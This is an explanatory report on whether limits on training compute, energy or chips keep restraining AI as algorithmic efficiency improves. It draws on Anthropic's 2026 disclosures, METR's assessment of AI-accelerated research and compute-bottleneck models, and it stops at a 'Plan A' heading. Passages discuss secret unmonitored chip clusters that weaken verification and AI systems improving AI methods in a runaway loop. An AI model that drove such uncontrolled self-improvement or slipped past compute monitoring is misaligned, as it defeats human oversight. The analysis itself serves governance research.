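# Whether limits on energy, chips or computing operations still restrain AI as efficiency improves

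## What limits on energy, chips and operations restrict, and what they leave free

Limits on AI inputs are rules that restrict the electricity, specialized chips or amount of arithmetic that developers may use to build artificial intelligence. Governments and researchers have proposed such limits to slow or stop the development of dangerous systems. Chips and power supplies are large, expensive and countable, whereas an AI system's abilities are hard to measure and may become apparent only after it is built. But the same electricity, chips and arithmetic yield more capable systems each year, so a fixed limit may restrain less over time. Researchers disagree about how quickly this happens and how far it applies to the most advanced systems.

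### Training compute, chips and energy

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters. During training, computers run text, images or other data through the model and adjust the parameters to improve its output. This takes a vast number of simple arithmetic steps, such as multiplications, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the total for Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25, or 38 followed by 24 zeros.

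Developers spend this much because more compute has tended to produce better models. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as compute grows along with data and parameters, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Its ability to do real tasks also rises, but less predictably and sometimes in jumps.

The article compares compute to the distance that a car travels. The speed of the car then corresponds to the speed of a chip, which engineers state in operations per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work this out for a single chip. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at full speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Large training runs use thousands of chips at once, and none of them works at full speed throughout, because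 chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for the results of earlier steps. The total is therefore:

operations = number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × time

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a formula for estimating training compute, which multiplies chip time by the chips' peak speed and by utilization. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, typically between 20 and 60% for language models according to Erben and colleagues. In one of the Commission's examples, an image generator needed 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. Assuming a peak of 300 trillion operations per second for each chip and 50% utilization, the Commission estimates that training took about 10^23 operations (FLOP).

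Electricity offers another route to the same total:

operations = energy × operations per joule

A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in one second. A modern AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer from the research group Epoch AI.

Both equations apply to a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, at 40% utilization. A developer needs about 29,000 of these chips to finish in 100 days. At 1,000 watts each, they use about 70 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other overheads. A developer with half as many chips could do the same work in 200 days using about the same energy.

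### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

How capable the finished model is depends on one more factor, algorithmic efficiency: the amount of capability that a given number of operations yields. Developers raise it with better model designs, better training procedures and better data. It is separate from progress in hardware, which makes operations faster or cheaper but leaves the number that a given method needs unchanged. To put operations and methods on a single scale, researchers multiply them:

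effective compute = operations × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, which is set to 1 in a chosen base year. If methods then improve threefold, 10^25 operations count as 3 × 10^25 base-year operations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this measure to two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-2 and GPT-4. Training compute grew about 10,000-fold between them. Assuming that methods improved threefold a year for four years, efficiency adds a further factor of about 80, so effective compute grew roughly 800,000-fold. The paper also warns against extending such calculations too far. Scale and better methods complement each other, so a gain of many orders of magnitude in one may not make up for a standstill in the other.

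When algorithms become more efficient, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability, and they can reach a higher level with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures these two effects separately, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls them the access effect and the performance effect. In the 2023 paper's model, the developer with the most compute reaches a new capability first. Further efficiency gains let smaller developers reach it too, but by then the largest developer has reached a more advanced one.

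### Which improvements each cap leaves free

A cap is a limit that developers may not exceed. It fixes one or more of the factors in these equations, and developers can still improve the rest. In the table, "free" marks an improvement that gives developers more effective compute for training without exceeding the cap.

| Cap on | Better algorithms | Running chips longer | Faster chips | More operations per joule |
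|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in a training run | Free | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Energy | Free | No gain | Only if they also do more per joule | Free |
| Number of chips | Free | Free | Free | No gain by itself |
| Total chip performance | Free | Free | No gain: fewer chips allowed | No gain |
| Existing stock of chips (a freeze) | Free | Free | No gain: no new chips | No gain: no new chips |

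Only the cap on operations leaves better algorithms as a developer's sole way to make progress, because running chips for longer doesn't allow any more operations. But a cap on each run doesn't limit the number of runs, so faster chips would let a developer finish one run sooner and start another. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) considers a stricter cap on the total operations a developer or researcher uses in a given period, for example 10^21 FLOP a month. Regulators could enforce it by rationing time on central computers or through counters built into the chips.

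Barnett contrasts such budgets with caps on total chip performance. A cap of 5,000 trillion operations per second would allow a person or company to own five H100s or sixteen A100s. The owner could partly get around this cap by running the chips for longer or at higher utilization. At 40% utilization, five H100s perform about 5 × 10^21 operations in a month and twelve times as many in a year.

A cap on the number of chips is looser, because owners can replace old chips with faster ones. Epoch AI broke down the growth in leading models' training compute and found that hardware speed had risen 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. If a cap had stopped only the growth in the number of chips and the other two trends had continued, training compute would still have more than doubled each year.

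A freeze resembles a cap on total performance, except that it also bars replacements. The stock therefore shrinks as chips fail, and owners cannot swap in new ones that use less electricity. They can still move chips from serving users to training.

The effect of an energy cap depends on whether it limits power or total energy. A developer can stay under a limit on power, the rate at which a data center draws electricity, by training more slowly. If the cap instead limits total energy over a period, running the same chips for longer uses up more of the allowance.

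What a limit restricts also depends on what regulators count as training. The European Commission counts the computation that developers use to generate private training data with other models, including samples they throw away. It excludes exploratory research, even when that research makes training more efficient, and the computation used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs then teach a smaller one, known as distillation. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the long first stage of training, because later refinements take little compute and many different parties carry them out. They acknowledge, however, that those refinements can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when EU legislators drafted their AI law, but developers have since come to rely much more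 on later stages. These counting rules serve laws that only trigger duties, and a cap that copied them would leave the excluded activities unrestricted.

Number formats raise a similar problem. Chips can do arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers, and Epoch AI reports that halving the precision roughly doubles their speed. The Commission's rule counts every operation the same at any precision, so switching to a shorter format doesn't allow a developer more operations. A cap on total chip performance would have to specify the precision used to measure speed, or developers could gain by switching.

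### Caps and thresholds

A threshold is a level above which developers take on duties such as reporting or testing, but may still proceed. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators use thresholds as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look, then choose safety measures based on later evaluations. Most laws so far set thresholds rather than caps. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a developer whose model takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but may still build it.

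Some authors use "threshold" to mean what this report calls a cap. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), for example, describes an international regime of "training compute thresholds" in which states would prohibit any training run above a set size. The proposal would also move large clusters of chips into monitored data centers and restrict research that makes AI more capable in general, because better algorithms would otherwise make the cap less effective over time.

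When rising efficiency brings the compute needed to train a dangerous model below the threshold for reporting and testing, the developer no longer has to do either. If the limit is a cap instead, the developer may now train a model that the cap had ruled out.

### Two senses of "binding"

When people argue about whether a cap still "binds", they may mean that it limits the input, so developers would use more if the cap were lifted, or that it limits capability, keeping it below a level the government has chosen. Greater efficiency can make a cap bind more in one sense and less in the other.

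Let C be the number of operations a cap allows and A algorithmic efficiency, so that effective compute is A × C. Let V be the value to a developer of a model with that much effective compute. One more permitted operation is worth A × V′(AC), where V′ is the value of one more unit of effective compute. Better methods raise A, so each extra operation adds more effective compute. They may also lower V′, since a developer with an excellent model may have less use for a slightly better one. If value grows with the square root of effective compute, a fourfold gain in efficiency doubles the value of an extra operation. If value grows logarithmically, the value of an extra operation stays the same, and if it levels off faster than that, an extra operation becomes less valuable.

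So efficiency does not always make a capped input more valuable, but the market for AI chips looks more like the square-root case than one where demand has levelled off. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of leading systems doubled annually even as their performance per watt rose 1.34-fold a year. Investment was also growing, so these figures cannot show that efficiency caused the extra demand.

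Suppose a government caps training at 10^26 FLOP to prevent any model from exceeding the capability that this much computation can produce today. A few years later, training may be efficient enough for developers to go well past that level without exceeding the cap. They may still lobby harder than ever for a larger allowance and be willing to pay more for it, so strong demand for computation is poor evidence that the cap still keeps models below the chosen level. Even a cap that no longer does so may hold capability below what developers would otherwise have reached, which can matter a good deal if the aim is to gain time.

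### How soon a cap loses a factor of ten

The speed of this erosion follows from the definition of effective compute. If algorithmic efficiency multiplies by g each year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / g^t after t years. The requirement falls to 10^25 FLOP after ln 10 / ln g years, which is about 2.1 years if g is 3, 1.3 years if g is 6, and 0.8 years if g is 16. These three rates are assumptions, and the estimates that Barnett cites range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

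Once efficiency has improved tenfold, a developer who uses the full allowance of 10^26 operations can do what would take 10^27 today. Another developer can repeat today's result in 100 days with about 2,900 chips instead of 29,000. To hold the original level, a government would have to lower its cap to 10^25, and then to 10^24 after another tenfold gain. Efficiency gains also make monitoring harder, because inspectors have to watch ever smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needs 10,000 H100s one year but only about 1,000 two years later, if efficiency triples each year.

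A cap on energy or on the number of chips weakens faster than a cap on operations, because better hardware can still add computing power. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips do 40% more operations per joule each year, effective compute under an energy cap grows 4.2-fold a year. It increases tenfold in 1.6 years, compared with 2.1 years under a cap on operations. Under a cap on the number of chips, the same increase takes 1.5 years if each year's chips are 1.6 times as fast as the last year's and owners immediately replace all their old ones.

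These figures all concern a result that a developer has already achieved with 10^26 operations. Methods that let others repeat that result with fewer operations may do less for a developer trying to reach a capability that no model yet has. The calculation also keeps g constant, although researchers need computing power to find better methods and some caps would leave them with less.

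## The view that fixed limits soon stop restraining capability

Some critics expect rising efficiency to make any fixed limit on training obsolete within a few years. They reason that capability depends on effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and that a cap fixes only the number of operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects estimates that efficiency grows about three- to fourfold a year. At threefold a year, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would after five years allow models that would take 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP to train today, more than 200 times the cap. If AI systems take over part of the research, methods may improve faster, and the limit would stop restraining capability sooner.

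The argument assumes that better methods also make the most advanced models more capable, and that researchers can keep finding such methods under a cap. It therefore depends a good deal on how much computation the most advanced models have needed, which developers rarely publish.

### Hooker's critique of compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made a similar case in July 2024. She criticized the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in a White House executive order, which set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers based on her essay, argues that training compute is a poor guide to capability because developers also improve models with cleaner data, new designs and refinements after the main training run. Small models were already outperforming much larger ones. For example, Llama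 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

Some of Cohere's examples are weaker evidence than it suggested. A model with few parameters can take more operations to train than a larger one if the developer uses enough data. Cohere also said that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to classify cats in images, and that a year later researchers solved the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips. But graphics chips perform far more operations per second, so the smaller machine may not have done much less arithmetic. The example is stronger evidence against a cap on the number of chips than against a cap on operations.

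Hooker was right about where much of the improvement would come from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public data and public methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Refinement after pretraining, the first stage of training, has also brought large gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, meaning that they predicted unseen text about equally well after that stage, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at tasks.

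Other parts of the critique have held up less well. Cohere thought no existing model was likely to reach the thresholds, but Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released the same month, was well above the EU threshold. By April 2025, Epoch AI had counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26. Cohere also cited cases in which models got worse as training compute rose, but leading developers have kept buying more compute.

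The most important prediction for fixed limits was that more and more models below a threshold would be more capable than models above it, while receiving less scrutiny. In December 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published strong evidence that this had happened.

### Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He mainly discussed whether developers should use loss to pace their work. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also wrote that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records.

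Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same point on the social network X. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he added that many of the models took far less compute and that outsiders tend to overestimate how much is involved. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, reports that McCandlish also clarified that the totals include the stages after pretraining.

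A model that sets a new record in 2026 is more capable than every earlier model, including the two that Epoch AI had counted above 10^26 operations a year earlier, so Hooker's prediction has come true at the very top of the field. California and New York use 10^26 as the threshold in their AI safety laws, and Anthropic has proposed 10^25 instead.

Public estimates had indeed been high. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported. Anthropic had corrected outsiders before. In March 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the business professor Ethan Mollick, who had heard from the company that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future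 models would be much bigger. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were far more capable but still stayed under 10^26 FLOP.

Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capability in recent years, so a model's total training compute is a weaker guide to what it can do. According to 机器之心, he also wrote that as research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. A cap at 10^26 would not bind such a developer in either sense.

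Neither Kaplan nor McCandlish gave totals for individual models or explained how Anthropic counts operations. The counting method could change the totals. For example, the total for a distilled model may leave out the larger model it learned from. Developers also extend one pretraining run to produce several successive models, and may or may not count the shared beginning each time. The figure "less than 10^26" also doesn't show how a much lower cap, such as 10^24, would have affected these models.

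Training totals normally also leave out the experiments behind new methods, and Anthropic has a lot of computing power for those. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. By comparison, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company with far less of it might not have found the same methods, so the disclosures are stronger evidence against capping single runs than against capping a developer's total compute.

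### Monitoring chips when frontier models need fewer of them

Many proposals for international agreements on AI rely on inspectors who watch large clusters of chips. backslashN wrote that the disclosures look like very bad news for these proposals. One of them, Plan A, would have developers publish their algorithmic advances because it assumes governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN objected that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or may be already. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, inferred that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

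The arithmetic supports the worry. At 40% utilization, about 8,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in a year, and about 800 can perform 10^25. Under Plan A, anyone running these chips in secret could also read about the latest methods.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the same forum about the hardware behind AI models, pointed out in reply to backslashN that McCandlish's statement covers only *most* of the year's models. Anthropic's strongest models, which it sells as Fable and Mythos, may well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and Opus 5.5, from the tier below, probably did too. Nesov argued that the usefulness of a cap depends on how much compute a developer needs before the more dangerous capabilities appear. If only the largest training runs produce them, a cap can still hold them back while allowing many other good models.

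Nesov illustrated this with an outsider's guesses. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods discovered since make training three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match its successor, Fable 5.2. Nesov expects Anthropic's next large model, whose pretraining the company has put off until January 2027, to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Nesov also thinks Anthropic may have trained one of the cheaper models, Opus 4.8, partly by distillation from the larger Mythos 5. In that case, a cap that ruled out Mythos 5 would also have held back Opus 4.8, even if the total FLOP for Opus stayed within the limit.

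These guesses should be treated with caution, since Nesov had just halved an estimate of the computing power behind earlier Opus models, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. If they are roughly right, a cap of 10^26 would have kept Anthropic from training Fable 5.0 when it did. But the threefold efficiency gain that Nesov assumes already brings such a model down exactly to the cap, and any further gain would bring it below. A cap of 10^25 would rule the model out for about two more years if efficiency kept tripling annually.

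### When AI does part of the research

Such margins shrink faster if AI systems help to find the next improvement. The evaluation organization METR studied how much they already do this at Anthropic, with access to the company's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. METR also saw no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot retrace much of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most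 informative, to avoid helping competitors.

A simple calculation shows what such a speed-up could do to a cap. If AI doubles the pace at which researchers improve algorithms, developers get two years of progress in one. A threefold annual gain becomes ninefold, and the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold in about one year instead of 2.1. The effect is stronger if the pace itself keeps doubling every year. Starting from a rate of threefold a year, algorithmic efficiency A after t years is then given by:

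ln A = ln 3 × (2^t − 1) / ln 2

The first tenfold fall in required compute would take 1.3 years, the second 0.7 years and the third less than 0.5. To hold capability at a fixed level, a government would have to cut its compute cap a thousandfold in under two and a half years.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

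METR measured growth in capability, though, not algorithmic efficiency, and Anthropic's computing power was growing quickly over the same period. Faster progress in one part of training also does not always make the finished model improve faster. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, but indicators of capability have not accelerated to match.

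The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, questions whether AI's help with research caused the speedup at Anthropic. OpenAI's progress on a public capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the jump. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic had adopted the same change in training later. If so, the faster pace might last, but there would be less reason to expect it to keep rising, and a fixed cap would weaken at a steady rate instead of an accelerating one.

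## The view that physical computing power remains the bottleneck

Other researchers expect a cap to slow efficiency gains too. Developers find better methods largely by experiment, and experiments run on the same kinds of chips as training. The rapid recent gains also came while developers were adding far more computing power every year. If a government stopped that growth, efficiency might no longer triple annually, and a cap would hold capability down for longer than simple extrapolation suggests. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who used to run Epoch AI, hold versions of this view. Parker Whitfill of MIT and two co-authors have modeled it mathematically.

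### Why better methods take chips

A new training method is hard to judge without testing it. Researchers usually train one small model with the change and one without, compare them, and repeat the comparison at larger sizes, because some improvements fade as models grow. According to Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab, the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and confirm.

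Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, which comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labor here includes work done by AI. Doubling labor alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. Thomas Kwa guessed in a note for METR (2026) that AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research, which is almost exactly the figure the formula gives.

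Kaplan concedes on similar grounds that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. According to 机器之心's account of the argument, developers need huge amounts of it to run experiments, generate synthetic data and do reinforcement learning.

### The Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues also estimated, partly from OpenAI's tax filings, how much compute the company had used for experiments and training since 2018, and found that the total had also grown at a steady exponential rate. To convert dollars into operations, they had to guess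 at chip types, prices and utilization.

The first equation of their model links the time horizon Y to effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes research:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves. E is the compute spent on experiments, k is a constant, and λ determines how much extra experiments speed up research. The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

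growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

As methods improve, A^β rises and pulls the growth rate down, because the easy ideas have gone. Researchers can offset this only by running more experiments. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at the point where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

At recent rates of growth this takes a matter of months. Efficiency then grows in proportion to experimental compute.

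The last step combines the two equations. Effective compute grows at the growth rate of A plus the growth rate of C. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If experiments and training each keep a constant share of total compute, then:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total compute

Since the time horizon and total compute both grew at constant rates, γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, ten times as much compute lengthens the time horizon about eightfold. Roughly half of the growth comes from larger training runs and half from better methods found through additional experiments.

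To check that γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The methods within each family are nearly the same, so differences in time horizon should mostly reflect training compute. A single value of γ explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they corrected for models trained on an inefficient mix of data and parameters. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, although the gains level off slightly at the top of that range. This supports the first equation, but the claim that a cap would slow efficiency depends on the second, which the comparison doesn't test.

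### Delays if compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, which the news site The Information had reported. In that forecast, spending grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is greater for longer tasks and higher reliability because more of the progress toward them would have to happen after growth slows.

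If γ falls as compute rises, as the levelling off suggests it may, the model's delays lengthen, and AI becomes able to do week-long tasks seven years late instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues call this scenario mainly illustrative. Progress has sped up since they wrote, so the projected dates are probably outdated.

Growth in computing capacity has not yet slowed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data center doubled every seven months from August 2024 to June 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they can still grow by taking a larger share. Epoch AI expects that within a few years their growth may depend more directly on how fast the world makes chips, which could slow progress in capability.

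A legal cap could stop the growth of compute much more abruptly, but its effect would depend on which compute it covered. Under the model's equations, if a government froze the size of training runs but let experimental compute keep growing, the time horizon would still grow at about half its former rate. In one version of the model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses only a tenth of the combined compute for research and training, so a cap on single runs might leave most of that compute unrestricted.

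Freezing experimental compute as well would slow efficiency gains without ending them at once. If E stays constant, the second equation gives:

A(t) / A(0) = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

Here g is the continuous growth rate of A when the freeze begins. If efficiency was tripling each year, g is 1.1, and the compute needed for a given result would fall tenfold in 2.1 years at that rate. Under the freeze, the same fall takes about 4 years if β is 0.5, 8 years if β is 1, and 45 years if β is 2. The estimate of λ/β does not determine β, but the claim that growth settles within months fits a value of about 1 or more better than a much lower one. So even in this model, efficiency gains still weaken a cap on all compute, but much more slowly.

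### The feedback loop that the model leaves out

The model rules out self-sustaining software progress by assumption. Some researchers think AI systems could improve AI methods on a fixed stock of chips, and that the better systems would then find further improvements even faster, a process they call a software-only singularity. This cannot happen in the model because its second equation leaves out research labor, so adding AI researchers, however many, would not change the result. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption because they find it plausible and because it simplifies the mathematics, and they write that the model holds only as long as compute is the real constraint.

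An appendix adds human researchers to the model. If compute growth halves while OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45%, compared with 50% when researchers are left out. But the added term covers only human staff, and the number of AI workers could rise much faster.

The case against a runaway loop therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as estimates of how much further efficiency a leading lab's research yields as its inputs grow. For a loop to sustain itself without more chips, each doubling of efficiency has to produce at least one more. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate the return at just under one doubling when labor and compute grow together. If only labor grows, the return falls to about a third of that, and the loop dies out. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence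 explosion"?*, reaches a similar conclusion and thinks the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to run away, but admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

### Inputs that rose together

All these estimates rely on a historical record in which compute, research staff and efficiency rose together, so it's hard to tell which input produced the gains. In the figures Ho and Whitfill use for a leading lab, compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, research labor 2.3-fold and efficiency threefold.

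The record fits equally well whether compute alone drove efficiency, with each 1% of growth in compute raising it by about 0.85%, or labor alone did, with each 1% of growth in labor raising it by about 1.3%. If compute stops growing and labor doesn't, efficiency growth fades away if compute was the driver but continues at threefold a year if labor was. Whitfill and colleagues describe the link from compute to the time horizon as causal, but this comes from their second equation and not from the data.

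Researchers have tried to separate the effects of experiments and insight statistically. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), for example, uses data on four labs from 2014 to 2024. Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other, in a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Ho and Whitfill propose measuring this directly, for instance by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

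The same problem affects the evidence from Anthropic. Tadepalli notes that METR attributes about 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI. But when AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, which gives the company a strong reason to buy more research compute. Once Tadepalli accounts for such purchases, AI's share falls below half. This share matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra explains that a doubling of the pace counts toward the threshold only if the cause is plausibly AI and not growth in compute or other inputs. Tadepalli also concludes that the argument supports rules that restrict research compute.

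The speed-up is harder to explain with the strict model, in which compute is the only input to research. In that model, the pace of progress can double only if the growth rate of compute doubles, so a developer whose compute had been growing fourfold a year would need it to grow sixteenfold. Josh You's figures suggest that Anthropic's spending on compute has risen about fourfold a year on average since 2023. Unless its research compute recently grew much faster than that, something else contributed, and AI labor is the obvious candidate. METR saw no bottleneck, but Anthropic kept adding computing power, so its record can't show how far AI researchers would get with a fixed supply.

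### Erdil's forecast

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out a less absolute version of the view on 27 November 2026, in a podcast discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Erdil said they disagreed mainly about the software-only singularity, in which progress explodes on a fixed pool of chips and data. This would require the feedback loop to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement before dying out. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence and gives it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

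Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and Besiroglu opens with a chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI) titled "AGI will take another 3 decades".

A 10 to 20% chance is still a serious risk for a government that relies on a cap, since better methods alone could then make the cap ineffective within three years. Erdil nevertheless argued in the discussion that it is too early to pause AI development.

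## The view that a cap buys a limited delay

A cap that fails after a few years may still be worth having. On this view, better methods will eventually make any fixed limit ineffective, but the delay is valuable if researchers use it to make AI safer or governments use it to negotiate a stronger agreement. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, holds a version of this view, although it favors broader limits than a cap on training.

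In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose that the US government start with simple rules for its own companies. A pause could serve as a stopgap until better rules are ready, and the government would then try to extend those rules to other countries. Lifland and colleagues expect domestic limits to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer American methods to steal.

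### How much time a freeze buys

The length of the delay depends on how fast compute and algorithmic efficiency would otherwise have grown. If compute grows c-fold and efficiency g-fold each year, effective compute rises by a factor of G after:

years = ln G / (ln c + ln g)

Suppose a dangerous capability requires 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best models. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests leading labs could keep expanding training compute fivefold a year for another year or two. The table also assumes that efficiency would otherwise grow sixfold a year.

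| Case | Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 5-fold | 6-fold | 30-fold | 2.0 years |
| Compute frozen | No growth | 6-fold | 6-fold | 3.9 years |
| Compute frozen, efficiency grows at half the exponential rate | No growth | 2.4-fold | 2.4-fold | 7.7 years |

In these illustrative scenarios, the freeze adds 1.8 years if researchers keep finding better methods as quickly as before, and 5.7 years if the lack of new chips halves their pace. Most of the possible delay therefore comes from slower research, an effect nobody has measured well.

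Other assumptions shorten the delay. If AI doubled the exponential rate of efficiency growth, to 36-fold a year, the same gain would take 1.3 years without a freeze and 1.9 years with one, a difference of about seven months. The delay is also shorter if compute growth would have slowed anyway, which Epoch AI expects because larger computing projects take longer to complete. If compute would otherwise only have doubled each year, a freeze would add 1.1 years.

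The length of the delay also depends on when the freeze begins. If developers were only a tenfold gain away from the dangerous capability at that point, the freeze would add about seven months, even at the growth rates in the table. A government that waits until the danger is obvious gets much less delay from the same restriction.

### Plan A

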